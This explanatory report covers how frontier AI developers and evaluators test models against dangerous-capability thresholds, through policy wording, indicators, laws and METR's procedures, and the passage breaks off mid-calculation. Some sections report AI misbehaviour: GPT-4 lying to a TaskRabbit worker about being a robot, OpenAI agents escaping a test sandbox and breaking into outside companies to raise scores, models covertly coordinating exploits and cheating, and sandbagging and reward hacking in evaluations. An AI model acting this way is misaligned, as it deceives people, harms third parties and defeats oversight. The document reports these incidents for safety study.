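# Continuous evaluation of frontier AI systems against dangerous-capability thresholds

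## Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and the tests that track them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems repeatedly test them for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, and outside evaluators and governments run their own tests. The testers want to know whether a system has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards or some other action, such as halting development. Much of this work is still voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated such promises in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices law.

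A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. For longer tasks, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools (such as a code editor or browser), a memory and a loop in which it can act, see the result and act again. A model that works this way over many steps is called an agent. The same model may fail a task with one scaffold and pass it with another, so a test result applies to the combination of model and scaffold. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions for a model without a scaffold, while others require an agent to repair a piece of software or break into it.

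### Which abilities count as dangerous

Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a working definition in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026): a skill is dangerous if it eases an obstacle on a plausible route to harm. Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder, with some rungs already in place (money, training, materials) and others missing. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung but supplies no centrifuges, so it brings a novice hardly any closer to a weapon. A state with a civilian nuclear industry may gain a good deal from the same help.

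*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities worth testing for, including deception, political strategy and long-range planning. Company practice has since settled mostly on three: help with biological weapons (many policies add chemical ones), cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. These were the abilities covered most often in the twelve companies' policies that METR, a non-profit evaluator, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

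Of the three, weapons work faces the most physical obstacles. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a wet laboratory found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multistage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not set a firm limit on how much current models can help a novice.

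A cyberattack happens entirely on computers and requires no laboratory. Developers also train models heavily on code, where it is easy to check whether an attempt succeeded. CSIS writes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

Unlike these two, automated AI research harms nobody directly, and much of what it produces will be useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two indirect effects. The first is that if AI systems find improvements that make the next systems better at finding improvements, other capabilities, including destructive ones, will arrive sooner, and institutions that already need years to understand a technology will have less time to do it. The second concerns what the paper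 calls the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents can produce more code and experiments than people can review, and a faster pace raises the stakes of each decision. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the familiarity with the code that lets them notice when something is wrong.

None of this is certain. Agents leave extensive logs, which could make their work easier to audit than a person's, and automated research could produce better tools for oversight. Much depends on whether safety research is as easy to automate as capabilities research. Chan and colleagues suspect that it may not be, because safety is harder to measure and a model may hide its misbehaviour. A shortage of computing power could limit the acceleration. Experts gathered by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,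 in July 2025 disagreed about how likely a dramatic speed-up was, and some saw automation as little more than a further advance in software tools.

Many people who work on frontier AI still take the prospect seriously. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can learn to understand or control the new systems (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

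### From a threshold to an action

A threshold is usually a written description of a capability, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Evaluators can't test that description directly, so they choose an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. One example is the share of novices who complete a mock procedure with the model's help, compared with the share who complete it without. Evaluators then run the test on a particular model with a particular scaffold. Someone must judge from the result, and from whatever else the company knows about the model, whether the model has crossed the threshold. That judgment should lead to an action, such as releasing the model, releasing it with added safeguards, tightening security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or stopping.

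A failure at any step, from setting a threshold to acting on the results, undermines the whole process. An evaluator can precisely measure a badly chosen indicator, and a company can reach the right judgment but fail to act on it. Capability thresholds are also limited because they describe what a model can do, which only partly determines the risk of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) points out that risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. A model can therefore become more or less dangerous even if its capabilities never change.

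The indicators differ greatly in how much time and expertise they take to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a rough order of escalation in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer can first compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. If the new model does clearly worse, the developer can stop there. If it does better, evaluators test for particular bottlenecks, such as the laboratory skills that novices lack. If the model appears to remove those bottlenecks, they can simulate a large part of the threat from end to end, with and without the model. The later tests are more demanding but give stronger evidence.

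*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues for agreeing on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute then does far less damage than one over the results. Once the results are in, everyone can see which interpretation of the threshold would delay the product. Many developers also set a lower, early-warning threshold that prompts closer assessment or preparation while there is still time for either.

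### Missing a threshold, or declaring one too early

A developer that doesn't notice its model has crossed a threshold will keep using safeguards meant for a weaker model. Some of the consequences are permanent. For example, the developer can't add safeguards to a copy of the model's weights that has already been stolen.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a simple mathematical model to show how tests can underestimate an AI system's dangerous abilities. The model places danger on a single scale and uses the highest level that any test detects as its estimate. This estimate is a lower bound, because a test can miss an ability that is present. If the tests have the same sensitivity, r, all along the scale, and the system's true ability has passed the threshold by a distance d, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is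 1 − e^(−rd). That chance is zero at the moment of crossing, about 63% when rd reaches 1, and about 86% when rd reaches 2. Under these assumptions, detection always lags behind the crossing, and more sensitive tests only shorten the lag. If no tests cover the range just above the threshold, r is zero there, and the chance of detection stays at zero until the system's ability has passed that range. The paper recommends spending on both tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, because a programme that builds only the first kind may have nothing ready when ability jumps.

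Their model leaves out false alarms by assuming that a test for an ability the system lacks always comes out negative. Real tests can produce false alarms, for instance when a benchmark measures recall of published facts and evaluators read the score as practical skill. If a company declares a threshold crossed too early, the resulting safeguards turn away legitimate users, and the company may lose customers to a less careful competitor if it delays a release. Musheno warns that heavy restrictions on cyber-capable models would also hold back the defenders who need those models to find and repair flaws. For governments, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Repeated false alarms might also teach people to ignore the next one, though that effect is hard to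 measure.

Whether it is worse to miss a threshold crossing or to declare one mistakenly depends on how disruptive the required response is. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that further testing would show their new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. That seems sensible when the safeguard is a filter on dangerous biology questions. The choice is much harder when the developer has promised to halt development, as OpenAI has for its highest level, "Critical", until its safeguards meet the standard for that level. Automated AI research is especially difficult because missing a crossing could speed up every other danger, while declaring one mistakenly could stop a company's main business.

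### How the practice began

OpenAI reported one of the first tests of this kind in its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4 so that ARC could test whether the model was able to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC's tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an odd-job service. When a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC nevertheless found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. Other experts hired by OpenAI found it poor at building working exploits for software flaws.

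ARC's staff could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and they never had access to the version that OpenAI released. That version had a longer context and was better at solving problems, and weakness in both areas had partly limited the earlier versions. The negative result therefore applies to a somewhat weaker model than the one the public received.

ARC's evaluation team became METR and made the exercise more systematic. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents and tested them on twelve tasks related to replication and adaptation. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers noted that better scaffolds or fine-tuning could make the agents more capable, and concluded that their tests could not rule out danger from near-future models.

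Shevlane and colleagues, whose group included members at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, set out how test results might govern decisions about training, release and security. METR proposed that companies write their own rules of this kind, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies. METR counted nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development.

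### Why one test before release stopped being enough

The early frameworks relied on testing models before release, much as car makers crash-test a new design before they sell it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that, unlike a car still in the factory, a powerful model can endanger people outside the company before it is released. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, and agents at work inside the company may pursue goals that nobody gave them. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they sell. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) later assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

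An incident in July 2026 showed that a check timed to a model's release date can come too late to protect outside companies. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. According to one timeline that Musheno cites, models in training had already used shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that had accidentally been made impossible. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training, but within days agents had rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate.

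Tests at release do not settle what a model can do either. Shevlane and colleagues gave two reasons in 2023 to keep testing afterwards: users discover applications and prompts that the developer never thought of, and the developer may retrain the model or connect it to new tools. Better scaffolds also extend what a model can do, so a test result from release day can go out of date even if the model's weights have not changed.

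Developers now release new models within weeks of one another, but the studies that give the strongest evidence about dangerous capabilities need human experts or volunteers and take much longer. A company that begins such a study on one model may already be selling the next by the time the results come in.

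## How companies write thresholds and choose indicators for them

Companies write a threshold before any model can reach it, sometimes years before, so they have to guess what such a model would do and how anyone would notice. This is especially hard for automated AI research, because several quantities could indicate the danger. Evaluators could measure a model's own ability to do research, or they could measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. They could also look only at results and calculate the acceleration factor, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in an earlier period. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for automated research, and between them they use all of these quantities.

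### The wording at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of the cost of employing them. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects overall AI progress at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

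Developers usually express progress as a multiple, so doubling the pace means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, giving a ninefold scale-up. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9).

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two levels for each kind of danger. In the definitions that METR quotes, High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that open unprecedented new routes. For what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement, a model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of it. The first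 is an agent that does research better than human scientists. The second is an improvement as large as a model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, with that pace kept up for several months.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It traces the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum set of abilities the model would need to cause that harm. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind also sets alert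 thresholds on particular tests. A score above an alert threshold is an early warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

Anthropic has no separate early-warning threshold for automated research, though it writes that adding earlier or easier-to-measure ones might be sensible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless uses "early warning threshold" for the doubling itself, presumably because the pace could double well before models can replace the whole research staff. (A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are at a given date.)

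| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | Leads or lags the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full replacement | Models' ability | Anthropic's research staff and their cost | Leads |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Pace of progress | The pace without significant help from AI, past and expected | Lags if observed, leads if forecast |
| OpenAI, High | Researchers' productivity | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Leads |
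| OpenAI, Critical (research agent) | Model's ability | Human research scientists | Leads |
| OpenAI, Critical (fast generations) | Pace of progress | Progress in 2024 | Lags |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of progress | "Historical rates", without dates | Lags |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Model's ability | Any Google team that works on improving AI | Leads |

These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose AI lets researchers write code twice as fast, and coding takes up half their time. They finish the same work in three quarters of the time, which makes them a third more productive. If a shortage of computing power means they spend the saved hours waiting for experiments to run, progress speeds up by less than a third. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's High level and still be far from Anthropic's doubling.

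The baseline matters as much as the multiplier. Anthropic used to compare progress with the average between early 2018 and early 2024, which it estimated at about 35-fold growth a year in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Doubling that pace would have meant two years' growth in one, or roughly 1,000-fold. Its newer example uses a baseline of ninefold growth a year, and doubling that pace gives 81-fold. The ninefold figure is only an illustration, but it shows that "double" means little without a reference period. OpenAI does name a baseline year, 2024, but its researchers already had AI tools then, so its High threshold measures the gain over early tools rather than over no tools.

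### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt further tests instead. At the same time, it added a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach by either fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. In March 2025 the company made each of these a separate level.

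On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has no entry-level threshold. A new threshold for AI systems with the access and skill to carry out serious sabotage serves part of the old one's purpose. The only remaining test for automated research is whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one.

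The February rewrite also loosened the link between crossing a threshold and how the company must respond. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold.

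Readers then pointed out that "compressing" two years of progress into one could refer either to the pace of progress or to researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace.

Under Anthropic's July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only restores progress to its earlier pace. Suppose a shortage of computing power would cut progress to 40% of its earlier pace without AI's help, and AI's contributions brought it back to 100%. Progress would be 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. The threshold requires both r ≥ 2c and r ≥ 2h, where r is the current pace, c is the pace the company would expect today without significant AI contributions, and h is the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in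 which AI systems build better successors that in turn build better ones, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. A drawback of the revision is that a company in this position would depend on AI for most of its progress, and the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe could be just as wide.

Anthropic says in the same changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One reason is that c has to be estimated, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing in 2026 without its own models.

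### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the thing it tracks happens, and a lagging indicator changes afterward. OpenAI uses both terms in defining its Critical threshold, where the research agent is the leading indicator and the run of fast model generations is the lagging one. If a generation takes four weeks and OpenAI waits three months to be sure the pace will last, it will have built about three generations of models before it declares the threshold crossed. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has a similar drawback because it requires that progress has already accelerated.

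Measures of pace also lag because they depend on finished models. Benchmarks measure the latest models, but the research behind those models took place months earlier, and it takes several models to tell a change of trend from noise. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic described this problem in its securities filings. On 26 October 2026 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. When it announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold, it relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this because it uses the words "observe or expect".

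A forecast gives a company more time to act than an observed trend, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they need the assumptions behind it as well as the data. Zinner notes that METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's data, listed forecasts for future models among the things it could not pass on because of the company's redactions. Leading indicators also depend on a causal theory. A model that does well on research tasks will accelerate progress only if those tasks were holding progress back; otherwise, the indicator gives a false alarm.

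### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators use indicators in two kinds of argument. In a rule-out argument, they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it fails a task that any model with the ability could do. In a rule-in argument, they conclude that a model has the ability because it demonstrates the ability itself, or something so close to it that little doubt remains.

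Rule-out tests take little effort because their tasks can be much easier than the dangerous work they are meant to rule out. If a model cannot repair a modest piece of software in an afternoon, it cannot run a research department. Anthropic's early autonomy tests worked this way, using tasks that would take an expert between two and eight hours. However, a failure may reflect a poor test unless evaluators have done good elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training to get a model's best performance. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts.

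An example with invented numbers shows how such an argument can weaken as models improve. Suppose a model above the threshold would pass a test 95% of the time, and a typical model below it only 10% of the time. A failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 18 (0.90/0.05), which is a strong argument for safety. A pass multiplies them by 9.5 (0.95/0.10). A few generations later, models still below the threshold pass 90% of the time. A pass now multiplies the odds by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90), so it is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. But failures are now rare, so the developer can seldom use the test to rule out danger. A test is called saturated when nearly all of the best models pass it.

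Evaluators do write harder tests, but the harder a test becomes, the more it resembles the research staff's work, which takes months and involves many people. To confirm definitively that models had crossed Anthropic's replacement threshold, evaluators would have to hand that work to models and see whether it continued. To confirm the acceleration threshold, they would have to wait until progress had doubled, which brings back the lag. Biology and cyberattack are easier to test because evaluators can come fairly close to the dangerous act without causing harm, by running a laboratory trial with volunteers or letting an agent attack a realistic copy of a company network.

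Passing the hardest available tests of automated research still falls far short of demonstrating the ability itself, so companies have to rely on judgment. Anthropic was already doing so in early 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that, with most autonomy tests saturated, the company based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey has some value because people who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that no benchmark catches, but the sample was small and the respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging.

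In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. Instead, it would argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its first policy had also included a safety buffer, so that a model's effective compute could grow sixfold before the model reached a threshold. Anthropic dropped that number because evaluation science could not support such precise predictions. This was probably realistic, but it left the company to decide case by case what "far enough" means.

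### How outside graders rate the frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI has published the most detailed independent grading of these policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company and criterion, the graders published a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

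Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the category that covers thresholds, the median was 17%, and combining the best practices would have raised the score to only 39%, the lowest such score of the four categories. For governance, the combined score was 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet.

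Twelve companies were scored against an ideal in which a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable indicator of risk and pairs it with an indicator of how well its safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the safeguard indicator must reach its own set value, and if it can't, the company pauses. None of the twelve scored as much as 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The thresholds for automated research have the same weakness. Google DeepMind does not say how much faster "substantially" is, and Anthropic asks only whether it is "plausible" that automation explains much of a doubling.

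Stelling and colleagues based their percentages on what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their grading also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. That rewrite and its later revisions define acceleration more fully but attach fewer firm obligations to crossing the threshold, so they might raise Anthropic's score in one place and lower it in another.

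The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than a company's written framework, using 33 indicators across six areas of the company's safety work. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed grading companies' frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but they did not apply their scheme to any company.

Vague wording now also has legal consequences. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Violations will be harder to prove if the framework is vague, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

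### Why the wording stays loose

Companies justify loosely worded thresholds by saying that they don't yet fully understand the risks. In a framework quoted by METR, Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they can fit different models while the understanding of risk is still developing. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Changes to its own thresholds give this some support. After a year, it stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In May 2026 it also rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which had been whether a model could significantly help a capable team cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. The threshold is now whether a model could stand in for a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded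 team would otherwise have to recruit. Evaluators can test this more directly because they can ask such experts to judge the model's work.

METR found that xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, relied on benchmark scores for their thresholds far more than most companies did. Magic promised to begin full tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Anyone could check that promise, but leading models soon passed the mark, and a score on programming exercises is weak evidence of whether a model could do a research team's work.

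Critics object that a company that can adapt a threshold can also move it to avoid crossing it. Stelling and colleagues found cases in which companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and note that without a record of changes, outsiders can hardly tell this from honest revision. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would modify the threshold. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee accepts part of this criticism, explaining that the company could always revise its policy, although readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

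Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, and its board must approve them, but the July revision shows that such changes are still hard to judge from outside. The revision took effect on 8 July 2026 and excluded one way of crossing the automated-research threshold. METR later thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic gave a coherent reason for the change and still declared the threshold met in November under the new wording, which counts against the suspicion that it was avoiding that result. A company could avoid this suspicion by publishing its assessment under both the old and the new wording whenever it revises a threshold that its models are close to.

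Even with a perfectly defined threshold of twofold acceleration, someone would still have to judge whether the company had crossed it, because the estimate of the acceleration is so uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3.

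## When testing happens and how one round is run

Test results go out of date, so a developer has to decide how often to retest and what should trigger an earlier round. California and the European Union now regulate part of that decision, but companies still decide most of it themselves.

### What sets off a round

When to test for an ability depends on when it could first do harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people with few resources can usually misuse a model only once it is widely available, so developers can leave tests for that kind of misuse until shortly before release. Tests for autonomous action, or for help to an adversary skilled enough to steal the weights, need to come earlier because these can be dangerous before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires a model at the High level to have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical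 level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so the company can't leave its tests for Critical abilities until the model is finished.

Developers know the size of a training run before it begins, so computing power is the earliest trigger for testing. According to the Forum, a developer may exempt runs below a fixed amount of computation, unless the model specialises in a risky area, such as biological sequences. For larger runs, research and testing teams consider whether new algorithms will make the computing power more effective and whether the company plans a major launch. A computing cut-off now misses more model improvements than it once did. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

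Some developers also test the model while it trains. They run quick automated benchmarks on checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and look for scores that break with the pattern of earlier generations. A jump in a risky area calls for fuller tests at once, and perhaps tighter security for the rest of the run. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be broken or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). Early in training, these quick checks can miss capabilities, because a model that has not yet been fine-tuned may fail a benchmark regardless of what it has learned.

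Sometimes a developer runs new tests because of what staff see when they use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and only then restored limited access. Running the existing tests more often would not have helped, because there were no tests for these failures yet.

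In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its then-unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company used smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the model behaved.

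OpenAI also made continuous monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (the word fragments a model writes in) and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This takes roughly 20% more computing power. According to Constantin, the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have shown that the estimate was wrong.

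Since then OpenAI has moved its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI was still working out the rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

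A new scaffold is probably the easiest trigger to miss, because nobody has to retrain the model and people outside the company may have built the tools. Testing on a fixed schedule catches such changes even if nobody has noticed them. A fixed schedule also suits trials with human volunteers, which cost too much to repeat for every model. The Forum suggests running these trials periodically and applying the results to representative models.

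### What the law requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under both laws, a developer must publish the transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a modified version of an old one. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also summarize in the report how they assessed catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.

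Large developers also have duties between releases. Under the New York law, they will have to send the state a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of frontier models (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California already has a similar requirement but lets a company set another reasonable schedule. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

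Neither law sets how often a company must test, and a developer that rarely assesses its internal models will have little to summarise. The laws constrain companies more through their own frameworks, which must describe how they assess risk from internal use. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, so a company that commits to quarterly tests in its framework is bound more tightly than one that promises to test "regularly".

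In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. The code calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and for lighter tests at trigger points that the developer defines in advance, for example by time or training compute.

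According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has promised under these rules to reconsider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if a new integration raises the risk. The integration condition covers the new scaffold, which the two state laws do not clearly address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps these legal commitments separate from the Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The same model could therefore need an assessment under one document but not the other.

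### One round, step by step

Each round of METR's best-known evaluation, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, produces a time horizon for a model. This is the task length, measured in human expert working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

METR begins by arranging access and learning how the model behaves. For an unreleased model, METR sets up access controls and debugs the developer's interface. For a model with public weights, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and retains no data, because some of METR's tasks are private.

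The next step is elicitation, in which METR's staff try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it (Claude Code and Codex are commercial examples) and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger test set. If they adjusted the scaffold on the test tasks, the score would partly reflect how well they had fitted it to those tasks.

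The agent runs each task in the test set six times independently, within a limit on time and tokens. That comes to about 1,000 runs, which implies roughly 170 tasks. The runs should take a day, but METR often has to restart because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

METR then checks the scores. A pass may come from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring or the test environment instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a model that ran out might have succeeded with more. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

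Those checks can determine the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access, including a "railfree" version of the model (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

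Evaluators have little time to test a model before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policy, and left that judgment to the company.

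METR also lacks the capacity to test every model. In May 2026 its list of time horizons had no entry for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR had added Google's Gemini 3 Pro about eleven weeks after its release. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and never succeeds. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the expression equal to 0.05:

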